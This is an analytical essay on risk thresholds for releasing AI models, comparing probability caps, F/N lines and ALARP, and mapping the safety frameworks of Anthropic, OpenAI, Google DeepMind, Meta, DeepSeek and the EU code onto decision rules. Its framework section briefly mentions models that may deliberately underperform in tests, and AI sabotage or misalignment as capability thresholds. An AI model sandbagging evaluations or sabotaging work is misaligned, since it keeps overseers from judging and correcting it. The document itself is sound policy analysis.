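A board that cannot rank its release options can still decide how much risk it will accept and reject any option above that limit. A risk threshold is such a limit, expressed as a likelihood and severity of harm. The developer estimates the risk of a release. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again, and it releases the model only once the estimate is within the threshold.

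Suppose the board accepts at most a 1% chance of losing 100 units or more, and thinks the probability of a strong attempt is 3%. General release fails this rule because it carries a 3% chance of losing 300 units. Adding a second filter that stops two out of three strong attempts would reduce that chance to 1%, so the release would pass. Giving access only to vetted users would also pass, because a strong attempt would then lead to a loss of 20 units.

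### Three kinds of limit

The limit in this example caps the probability of a given harm. A developer could instead cap expected harm, which is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability, with the benefits left out. Or it could set a limit at every level of severity, so that worse harms have to be less likely. Engineers do this for accidents that kill several people at once, using an F/N diagram, which plots the frequency F of accidents with N or more deaths against N.

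The limit on such a diagram is usually a line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the formula

F(n) ≤ C / n^α,

where C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. If α is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths have to be ten times as rare. If α is 2, they have to be a hundred times as rare.

The table applies these limits to the running example, replacing deaths with units lost and frequencies with probabilities. The last two columns give the smallest C at which an option stays within the line at every loss.

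| Release option | Chance of losing 100 or more | Expected harm | Smallest C, α = 1 | Smallest C, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted access | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| General release | 1% | 3 | 3 | 900 |
| Old filter | 1% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1,225 |
| Open weights | 10% | 13 | 10 | 1,600 |

A 1% cap rules out only Open weights. It treats General release and Old filter the same because it doesn't account for how far a loss exceeds 100. A line with α = 1 and C = 1 also allows a 1% chance of losing 100, but only a 0.33% chance of losing 300, so it rules out General release too.

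### Figures from aviation and nuclear safety

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the risk limits that other industries use. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives such a figure from an overall aim of less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

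In UK nuclear safety, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, also limits radiation doses according to how often a fault occurs. A fault that happens more than once in 1,000 years may expose someone on site to at most 20 millisieverts. The limit rises to 200 millisieverts for faults that happen between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and to 500 for rarer ones.

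Dutch nuclear regulators use a line with α = 2, which allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000.

According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. But the limits for an accident with 1,000 deaths range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. A developer that borrowed a figure could therefore find a precedent for a very strict limit or one 100,000 times looser. It would also struggle to show that it met the strict limit, because confirming a rate of even one in a billion from experience alone takes about 3 billion trials without a failure.

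### As low as reasonably practicable

A single risk limit gives a developer just below it no reason to reduce the risk further. British safety law deals with this by requiring risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The idea goes back to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 1988) published guidance on tolerable risk, as the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station had recommended.

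ALARP applies between two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable in all but extraordinary circumstances, and a risk below the lower limit needs no further reduction. The consultancy Risktec describes a risk between the limits as tolerable only if reducing it is impracticable or would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, notes that HSE does not define "gross", though HSE suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances.

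In the running example, the release decision depends on the missing definition. Suppose General release falls between the two limits. Changing to Trusted access would avoid 2.8 units of expected harm and give up 5.76 units of expected benefit, about 2.06 times as much. If the board considers that ratio grossly disproportionate, it can keep General release. Otherwise, it must restrict access. Changing from Trusted access to Withhold would give up 19.8 times as much expected benefit as it avoided in expected harm. These ratios equal the weights on losses at which the best option changed, so ALARP does not settle the board's disagreement about values unless somebody sets the ratio that counts as gross.

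### Thresholds and dominance

A threshold applies to each option separately, so an option can pass even if another is better. Under the 1% cap, Old filter passes although General release is better in every state. A developer that takes the first option to pass could release the model with the worse filter. Removing dominated options first prevents this, but the developer still needs another rule to choose among Withhold, Trusted access and General release.

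If option A has first-order dominance over option B, a probability cap cannot reject A and pass B, which would be a worse fault. A's chance of losing 100 or more is no higher than B's, so A passes whenever B does. The same is true of an F/N line, which is a set of such caps.

A risk threshold can, however, conflict with second-order dominance. Suppose one release has a 2% chance of losing 100, another has a 0.9% chance of losing 400, and both are otherwise worth 0. The first has second-order dominance over the second, so everyone who is not risk-seeking should accept that it is at least as good. But only the second passes a 1% cap on the chance of loss.

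A limit on conditional value at risk, the average outcome in a chosen worst fraction of cases, avoids this problem. A dominant option's average is at least as high for every fraction, so it passes whenever the dominated one does. In the worst 5% of cases, the dominant release loses 40 on average and the dominated one loses 72. A limit on expected harm, the average shortfall below zero, also works because a dominant option's expected harm is never larger.

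If p may be anywhere up to 3% and the board applies the cap to the top of the range, General release and Old filter fail too. That leaves Trusted access as the only release option, which is also the option selected by the worst-case rule. But under the cap, General release would fail even if it were worth 1,000 units when nobody attempted serious misuse. This is the main objection to a cap for anyone who would accept some risk for a large enough benefit.

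Abrahamsen and Aven (2008) show in *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making* that using such criteria can violate the independence axiom of expected utility. For example, suppose p, the chance that General release loses 300, is 2%, and the board picks the option with the higher expected value from those that pass the 1% cap. It picks Withhold over General release, which fails the cap. If there is a 50% chance that a regulator will block the release, the chance of losing 300 falls to 1%, so General release passes and the board picks it. Under independence, the possible block should not change which option the board prefers. The developer could also get General release past the cap by making it depend on a coin toss.

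### Objections to F/N lines

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that F/N limits can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set out the argument using a measure of how intolerable a system is:

v = the largest value of F(n) / C(n) over all n,

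where C(n) is the limit for accidents with n or more deaths. A system is tolerable if v is at most 1.

One objection is that v depends only on the severity at which the system comes closest to its limit or exceeds it most. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, notes that when α is 1, any single type of accident on the line has the same expected number of deaths, whatever its severity. But a system that touches the line at every number of deaths from 1 to 1,000 has about 7.5 times as many expected deaths as a system with only one such type of accident, and v is 1 for both.

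For the same reason, F/N lines can conflict with second-order dominance. With α = 1 and C = 3, a release with a 3.1% chance of losing 100 fails. A release with a 2% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of losing 300 just passes, although the first release second-order dominates it.

Evans and Verlander consider inconsistency the more serious objection. If two systems are each just tolerable, the two together should be just tolerable when their limits are added. Suppose each system's limit is 1/n accidents a year with n or more deaths. One system has 0.1 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and another has 0.01 a year with 100 deaths each, so both are exactly at the limit (v = 1). Together they have 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, and their combined limit is 0.2, so v falls to 0.55. The combination looks much safer than either system alone, although neither system has changed.

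A developer could therefore get two unacceptable releases to pass by assessing them as one. If both accident rates were 20% higher, each system would fail on its own with a v of 1.2, but the two together would pass with a v of 0.66.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimize expected disutility, the average harm on a scale that can give large accidents extra weight. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* accepts that F/N limits have drawbacks but defends them as helpful in context, because they show how frequency relates to severity and a steep line favours designs with less potential for very large accidents. This is a good reason to draw the diagram, but a disutility scale can express the same aversion to large accidents without the inconsistency. To set that scale, someone has to decide how much worse 1,000 deaths at once are than 1,000 separate deaths, but the slope of an F/N line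 already implies a view on that.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their policies require further safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they refer directly to harm. Ability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. But because ability is easier to test than risk is to estimate, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

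The developer sets a risk threshold, models how the AI could lead to harm, and works out what level of ability would push the risk over the threshold. Suppose the risk threshold is a 1% chance of a successful strong attack, and the chance of a strong attempt is 3%. The release stays within the risk threshold if at most a third of strong attempts succeed. The developer then looks for the test score above which the model would help attackers succeed more often than that, and uses this score as the capability threshold.

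The indirect method still needs a risk estimate. If the probability of a strong attempt were 1%, every attempt could succeed without exceeding the limit, and the developer would not need a capability threshold. So the uncertainty about p that made the release options hard to rank also affects where the developer sets the threshold, although the test results may look precise.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that estimating AI risk is extremely hard because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant information is divided between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. Developers can object that a general-purpose model has too many uses to foresee. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can limit which effects count, much as the law does not hold people liable for everything they cause. They think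 thresholds are especially justified where a single event could do large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held responsible.

They also see practical benefits. A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a developer set equally strict limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons, though they note that risk estimates alone would be enough to divide safety spending consistently. A threshold also ties the estimates to a decision, so the developer has to act on them. And because a threshold limits the risk without prescribing how to reduce it, developers can look for better or cheaper safeguards.

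There is less agreement on how far to rely on numbers. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds that allow for uncertainty, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. PSA, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, warns that quantitative criteria alone do not support decisions well for completely new kinds of problem, and it puts more weight on caution and robust design where knowledge is weak. A new AI model is closer to that situation than an oil platform of a familiar design is. For now, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

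### Choosing the level

According to Koessler and colleagues, whoever sets a risk threshold has to make three trade-offs. The first is between harms and benefits, since a more useful activity can justify a looser limit. Benefits therefore count when the limit is set, but not each time someone applies it. Maritime regulators used aviation as a model to work out how much benefit should outweigh one death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. This method would work less well for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of scientific advances.

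The second trade-off is between reducing risk and limiting the cost of doing so. A regulator can loosen the limit where safeguards are expensive, or keep it fixed and count costs only in the ALARP region below it. The third is between blocking a safe release and allowing a dangerous one when the risk is uncertain. A stricter limit makes a dangerous release less likely, and Koessler and colleagues think this margin of safety should be larger for more serious and less reversible harms.

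The level also depends on what the threshold covers. A limit on risk over 12 months would fit the business cycle, but might leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Where AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the added, or marginal, risk. They would measure it in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

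### Safety margins and adding up risks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to leave a safety margin below their thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says the margin should allow for improvements to the model after testing, capabilities that the tests miss, and users who get round its safeguards. The paper also says that developers often leave such margins out. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends margins large enough to cover the uncertainty.

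If the board wants a margin of a factor of three below its 1% cap, the estimate can be at most 0.33%. If p is currently 1%, the developer needs a further safeguard that stops two thirds of strong attempts. At 3%, the top of the range for p, the safeguard has to stop eight out of nine. The board should check that it isn't counting the same uncertainty twice. If the range for p already covers doubts about how many attackers there are, the margin should cover something else, such as the chance that the new filter works less well than expected.

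Separate limits can also allow a total risk higher than any one of them. If a catastrophic cyberattack and a catastrophic biological attack each have a 0.6% chance, both pass a 1% cap, although the chance of at least one is about 1.2%. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total allowed risk about the same.

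*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that AI developers tend to judge each risk separately, and often don't say how they would combine them. Under one established approach, an increase in one risk is acceptable if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere. But a board would need a common unit to compare economic damage with deaths or violations of rights, and its members would again disagree about values when choosing one. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole release unacceptable.

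Risks also add up across releases. If 30 independent releases each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 26%. Limits on marginal risk can obscure this, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the total can keep rising in small steps. Koessler and colleagues add that if developers counted competitors' future models in the baseline, each could justify a reckless release by expecting the others to be reckless.

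### A limit fixed before the result

Unlike a ranking, a threshold can commit the developer before it knows the test results. Suppose a board ranks its options by expected value and then learns that p is 3%. Trusted access now ranks first, but the board can put General release back on top by raising that option's estimated benefit, assuming no serious misuse attempt, from 10 to 13.2. An outsider would struggle to prove the new figure wrong. If the board had already set a 1% cap on p, changing the benefit estimate would make no difference.

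Using a risk threshold as the decision rule strengthens the incentive to report a low risk. General release would meet the cap if the estimate of p fell from 3% to 1%, and the evidence may barely distinguish the two. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest having different people estimate the added risk at each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. This makes it harder for one person to skew the overall estimate, but small biases can still compound. If the risk is the product of five probabilities and each assessor lowers theirs by a fifth, an estimate of 3% becomes about 1%.

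This benefit is in some tension with the advice to let thresholds only inform decisions, because a developer that can override its limit hasn't committed itself to much. Koessler and colleagues offer a compromise in which crossing the threshold has fixed consequences short of a ban. The developer might have to carry out further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto.

Who sets the limit also matters. Norway requires petroleum companies to set their own criteria for major accidents, but *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) argues against leaving this to industry. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds for AI, and point out that food and drug companies do not make the final decision on whether their own products are safe. A regulator has less reason than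 a developer to favour a loose limit. But if the regulator relies on the developer's risk estimate, the developer can still influence which releases pass, so the regulator may need to make its own.

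## How published safety frameworks decide on release

Several AI developers publish policies for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organization that tests AI models, finds that these policies share features such as conditions for halting development and plans for oversight, but differ in approach. Reading a policy as a decision rule requires identifying what triggers a review, what the company then compares, who decides and whether benefits count. Anthropic and OpenAI do not describe their policies in terms of decision theory, so matching them to particular rules is partly a matter of interpretation.

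### Anthropic weighs risks against benefits

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. For each threat, it assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards. It then assesses the overall risk and says whether it believes the benefits justify that risk, and if so why.

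Under Anthropic's policy, a large enough benefit could justify a risk that a fixed cap would reject. This makes the policy closer to expected value than to a risk threshold. But Anthropic does not commit to using a scale of value, assigning numerical probabilities or deciding by the average outcome. A company that counts losses twenty times as heavily as gains could follow the policy as faithfully as one that counts them equally, and the two would release different models.

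Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much can depend on wording. Its headings on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, include the claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely". Many people would call both a 1% chance and a 3% chance very unlikely, yet in the running example 1% leads to General release and 3% to Trusted access.

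The judgement about benefits also compares releasing the model with not releasing it, not with other ways of releasing it. A board that made only this comparison would approve General release at a 3% probability of a strong attempt, even though Trusted access has the higher expected value.

Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new and far more destructive ones, opportunities for AI systems to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. It generally recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, so crossing a threshold does not automatically stop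 a release.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. Outside reviewers must examine a Risk Report if it covers models that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information.

These details come from version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) lists two later versions on its policy page. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3, effective 26 May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic mentions no change to the judgement about benefits in its summaries of the two updates.

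### OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

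OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers the model's abilities, the harm they could lead to, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The group's four considerations do not include benefits. OpenAI cites benefits as a reason for building AI at all, but a large benefit cannot make up for weak safeguards on a particular model. The test therefore resembles a risk threshold, except that OpenAI has published only how severe the harm must be, not how probable, so an outsider cannot tell whether a model with a 1% chance of causing severe harm would pass.

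If the safeguards are not good enough, the group can recommend stronger ones or a different form of deployment, and its recommendations should be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This suggests a rule of removing the options that are not safe enough and then picking the least restrictive of the rest. With a 1% cap on the probability of losing 100 units or more, and a 3% probability of a strong attempt, the rule would reject General release and choose Trusted access over Withhold. OpenAI lists restricting access to trustworthy users as one way to prevent misuse.

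Under its safety framework, OpenAI treats what testers get a model to do as a lower bound on its abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. If a model may be deliberately underperforming in tests, OpenAI will either find a way around this or use a conservative upper bound on its abilities. Using the upper bound resembles the worst-case rule, but it assumes the worst about what the model can do rather than about the value of releasing it.

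Publishing a model's weights can require a new assessment even if the model is already available, and testers should then fine-tune the model as attackers could.

OpenAI also has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) announced it in May to explain how the company's practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. According to the framework, OpenAI's two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A release could in principle be acceptable under one definition and not the other.

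### The missing standard for Critical models

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reached the Critical level in cybersecurity until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached critical cyber capabilities. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI then announced it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing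 thresholds, some of which dated from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the model as the company's first at the Critical level for cybersecurity and linked to the 2025 framework. The main advantage of a threshold is that a developer can set it before knowing the results. OpenAI had set the level of ability that would trigger a halt, but had not specified which safeguards would be enough to end it. It therefore had to decide that when it already had a finished model and a commercial reason to release it.

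OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before each expansion of access to a model. The model starts in isolated research environments and may then move to use by OpenAI's staff, and later by outside users. Isolation matters most at first, when the company knows little about how the model behaves. As access widens, the model's own behaviour and system-level controls matter more. OpenAI also describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back.

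Releasing in stages lets OpenAI learn from a more reversible step before taking a less reversible one, much like running a test while only vetted users have access. But each stage needs its own standard, and OpenAI says only that the combined protections must be sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek

Google DeepMind uses thresholds called critical capability levels. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), when a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch. The case has to show that the company has reduced the risks to manageable levels. "Manageable" has the same weakness as "sufficiently minimize", because people who accept different amounts of risk can all use the word.

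Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta stops developing a model if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. It weighs benefits only for models below this critical level. A board that followed such a rule would first apply a limit to catastrophic outcomes, then weigh the others using something like expected value. Its members could disagree about the value of ordinary benefits without reopening the question of catastrophe, but they would have to agree on which outcomes count as catastrophic.

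DeepSeek's December 2026 policy treats downloadable models separately from hosted ones. Its conditions for public download include a documented safety margin, which matters more for a download than for a hosted service because the company cannot recall the weights if it has underestimated the risk.

### The EU code and a draft American bill

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits signatories that develop the most advanced models to define criteria for acceptable risk. They must set tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and leave the safety margin discussed earlier. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must act, for instance by restricting the model, adding safeguards or withdrawing it.

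The code requires a threshold but lets each developer choose the level. A company with loose tiers and one with strict tiers could both comply if each can justify its choice to the regulator. The code makes the choice explicit, which helps outsiders challenge it, but does not make two companies' thresholds comparable.

Anthropic has drafted a bill for American lawmakers that would set legal thresholds for blocking a model, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, which cites Politico. The government could block a model if it found an imminent risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. The damage threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

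These reported limits specify a severity but no probability, so their reach depends heavily on what "imminent" means. Suppose one model is almost certain to injure 60 people next month, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million. If "imminent" means that harm is likely soon, the government could block only the first model, although the second has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. If it covers any chance of harm soon, the government could block almost every capable model. Lawmakers would need to add a probability threshold or leave the decision to an official's judgement.

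Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed broader legislation. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that the government could block unsafe models under this plan too. It also quoted Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would set a capability threshold that no benefit or safeguard could override.

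### Marginal risk as a change of baseline

Anthropic and OpenAI both take into account the risk that other companies' models pose. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a release and the risk without it, so it depends on what attackers could use if the developer withheld its model. A developer can therefore report a much lower marginal risk for the same model after a competitor releases a similar one.

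The running example assumes that attackers would have no comparable model. General release brings 10 units of benefit, and a strong attempt does 310 units of harm, which gives the -300 in the table. Suppose instead that, under either General release or Trusted access, nine tenths of the harm from a strong attempt would happen anyway with a competitor's model. The values after a strong attempt rise to -21 for General release and 1.6 for Trusted access. Even at a 3% probability of a strong attempt, General release now has a higher expected value than Trusted access (8.89 against 3.93), so changing the baseline reverses the decision.

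This calculation is right for one developer that cannot influence the others, but it causes problems when every developer makes it. Suppose five developers have models that would help attackers in much the same way. Without any of these models, the chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year is 1%. The first release raises it to 3%, and each further release adds 0.1 percentage points, because attackers need only one good model. After all five releases, the chance is 3.4%.

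Each of the five developers can truthfully report that its own model adds only 0.1 points to the risk from the other four. These figures add up to 0.5 points, but together the models have added 2.4. Withdrawing all five would remove most of the risk, even though withdrawing any one would barely reduce it.

Suppose the benefits of each model would justify an extra 0.3 points of risk. No developer should release first, since that adds 2 points. But if a single careless developer does, each of the others adds only 0.1 points and should follow. Once all five have released, the benefits justify 1.5 points of risk but the risk has risen by 2.4, which is worse than if nobody had released.

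A fixed baseline avoids the problem. OpenAI uses one for its High threshold in biology and chemistry, which compares the help a model provides with the help available from 2021 tools. In the example, each developer would then report the full 2 points that its model adds to a world without the others. But five such reports add up to 10 points, about four times the true total, and do not show that one developer acting alone could prevent very little. A developer would do better to report both figures, because they measure different things.

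OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but how far it may lower its safeguards still depends on how weak the other developer's are. If the other developer's filter stopped 20% of attacks, OpenAI could meet that condition with one that stopped 25%. The increase in overall risk might also look small, because so many attackers would already have what they needed.

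Anthropic relies more on procedure. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and uses marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal risk argument is a major part of the justification, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. These requirements make it harder to use the argument without disclosing it, but the approval rule doesn't limit how much risk the board and the trust may approve.

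### Should one company hold back alone?

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment, arguing that what matters to society is the total risk. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It says this has not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

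The five-developer example partly supports this. Once the other four have released, a developer that holds back alone gives up benefits worth 0.3 points of risk to remove 0.1 points. It needs a way to hold back together with the others, and Anthropic has replaced its old commitment with promises that depend on other developers.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
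| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises do not cover the case the argument is about, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. They also do not apply when the evidence about competitors is unclear, so uncertainty favours going ahead. For example, if Anthropic thought it 70% likely that nobody else would soon have such a model, that would hardly be clear evidence, and it would have no duty to delay. Anthropic stresses that it remains free to pause in any situation, but that gives competitors less assurance than a promise would.

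In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this makes future coordination harder among developers and with governments, because others will ask why they should commit themselves if Anthropic cannot. In the second part of the commentary, he describes the new policy as a plan that depends on trust, since the company can change it at any time.

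This criticism bears on the collective-action argument as well as on Anthropic's reputation. The argument treats competitors' behaviour as fixed, but Anthropic also hopes to influence them by example. thezvi lists getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop frameworks among the earlier policy's successes. Competitors that copied a commitment may also copy its removal. Anthropic could reply that pausing is a much greater sacrifice than writing a framework, so success with one is little evidence of success with the other. That is fair, but it also gives reason to doubt that competitors will follow the more demanding parts of Anthropic's new recommendations.

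Anthropic has since slowed down somewhat on its own. Common Dreams quotes a post in which Amodei says the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A short delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, so this does not contradict the argument, but it shows that a company can hold back alone to different degrees.

### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of channels

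OpenAI limited most users' access to Astra's cyber capabilities instead of withholding the model or giving everyone all its abilities. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, September 2026). OpenAI said the rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organizations and would reach paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI also planned to widen access to a less restricted version through its Daybreak programme.

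This release combines two channels from the running example. Most users get something like General release, while the most dangerous abilities stay under something like Trusted access. Suppose such a tiered release is worth 9 with no serious misuse attempt, 8 after a weak one and -100 after a strong one. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Release option | Value at p = 0.002 | Value at p = 0.03 | Largest regret |
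|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | 3.95 | 3.28 | 5.25 |
| General release | 9.20 | 0.52 | 5.12 |
| Tiered release | 8.69 | 5.64 | 0.51 |

The tiered release is better than Trusted access for every probability in the board's range. General release is still better than the tiered release if the probability of a strong attempt is below about 0.45%, so maximality keeps both. But the worst-case rule and minimax regret, which disagreed about the original options, now both choose the tiered release. When two rules disagree, a developer may gain more from designing another release option than from debating which rule to use.

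The result depends on how well the tiers keep attackers from the restricted abilities. If attackers could get around the public restrictions as easily as the ordinary filter, a strong attempt would do about as much harm as under General release, and the tiered release would be worse because it does less good. The developer therefore needs evidence about how well the tiers are separated, as well as about the model. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI would ask government agencies and independent organizations to evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before deployment. Those evaluations would test the model but not necessarily the vetting of users.

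### Which rules the frameworks resemble

The last column of the table is an inference from what each developer or government body requires.

| Framework | What a release has to show | Closest rule (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.1 | Benefits justify the remaining risk | Expected value, without fixed values or probabilities |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Risk threshold without a published probability, then the least restrictive option |
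| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A safety case shows that risks are manageable | Risk threshold without a published level |
| Meta, 2025 | The model is below the critical level, and its benefits are worth the remaining risk | Cap on catastrophic risk, then a weighing of benefits |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | The model meets conditions for download, with a documented margin | Risk threshold with a safety margin |
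| EU code | Risks are acceptable under the developer's own tiers, with a margin | Risk threshold that the developer sets |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No imminent risk of harm above the stated limits | Cap on severity without a stated probability |

Anthropic and OpenAI each name the people who decide on release, but neither gives a rule for options that have no single ranking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends deployment only if it is confident in the safeguards, so doubt counts towards withholding the model, much as under the status quo rule with Withhold as the starting point. OpenAI's leadership can still reject the group's advice.

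At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether the benefits justify the risks, and the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. If one gave harms a weight of 0.5 and the other a weight of 3, they could agree on every fact in the Risk Report and still not agree on whether General release is better than Trusted access.
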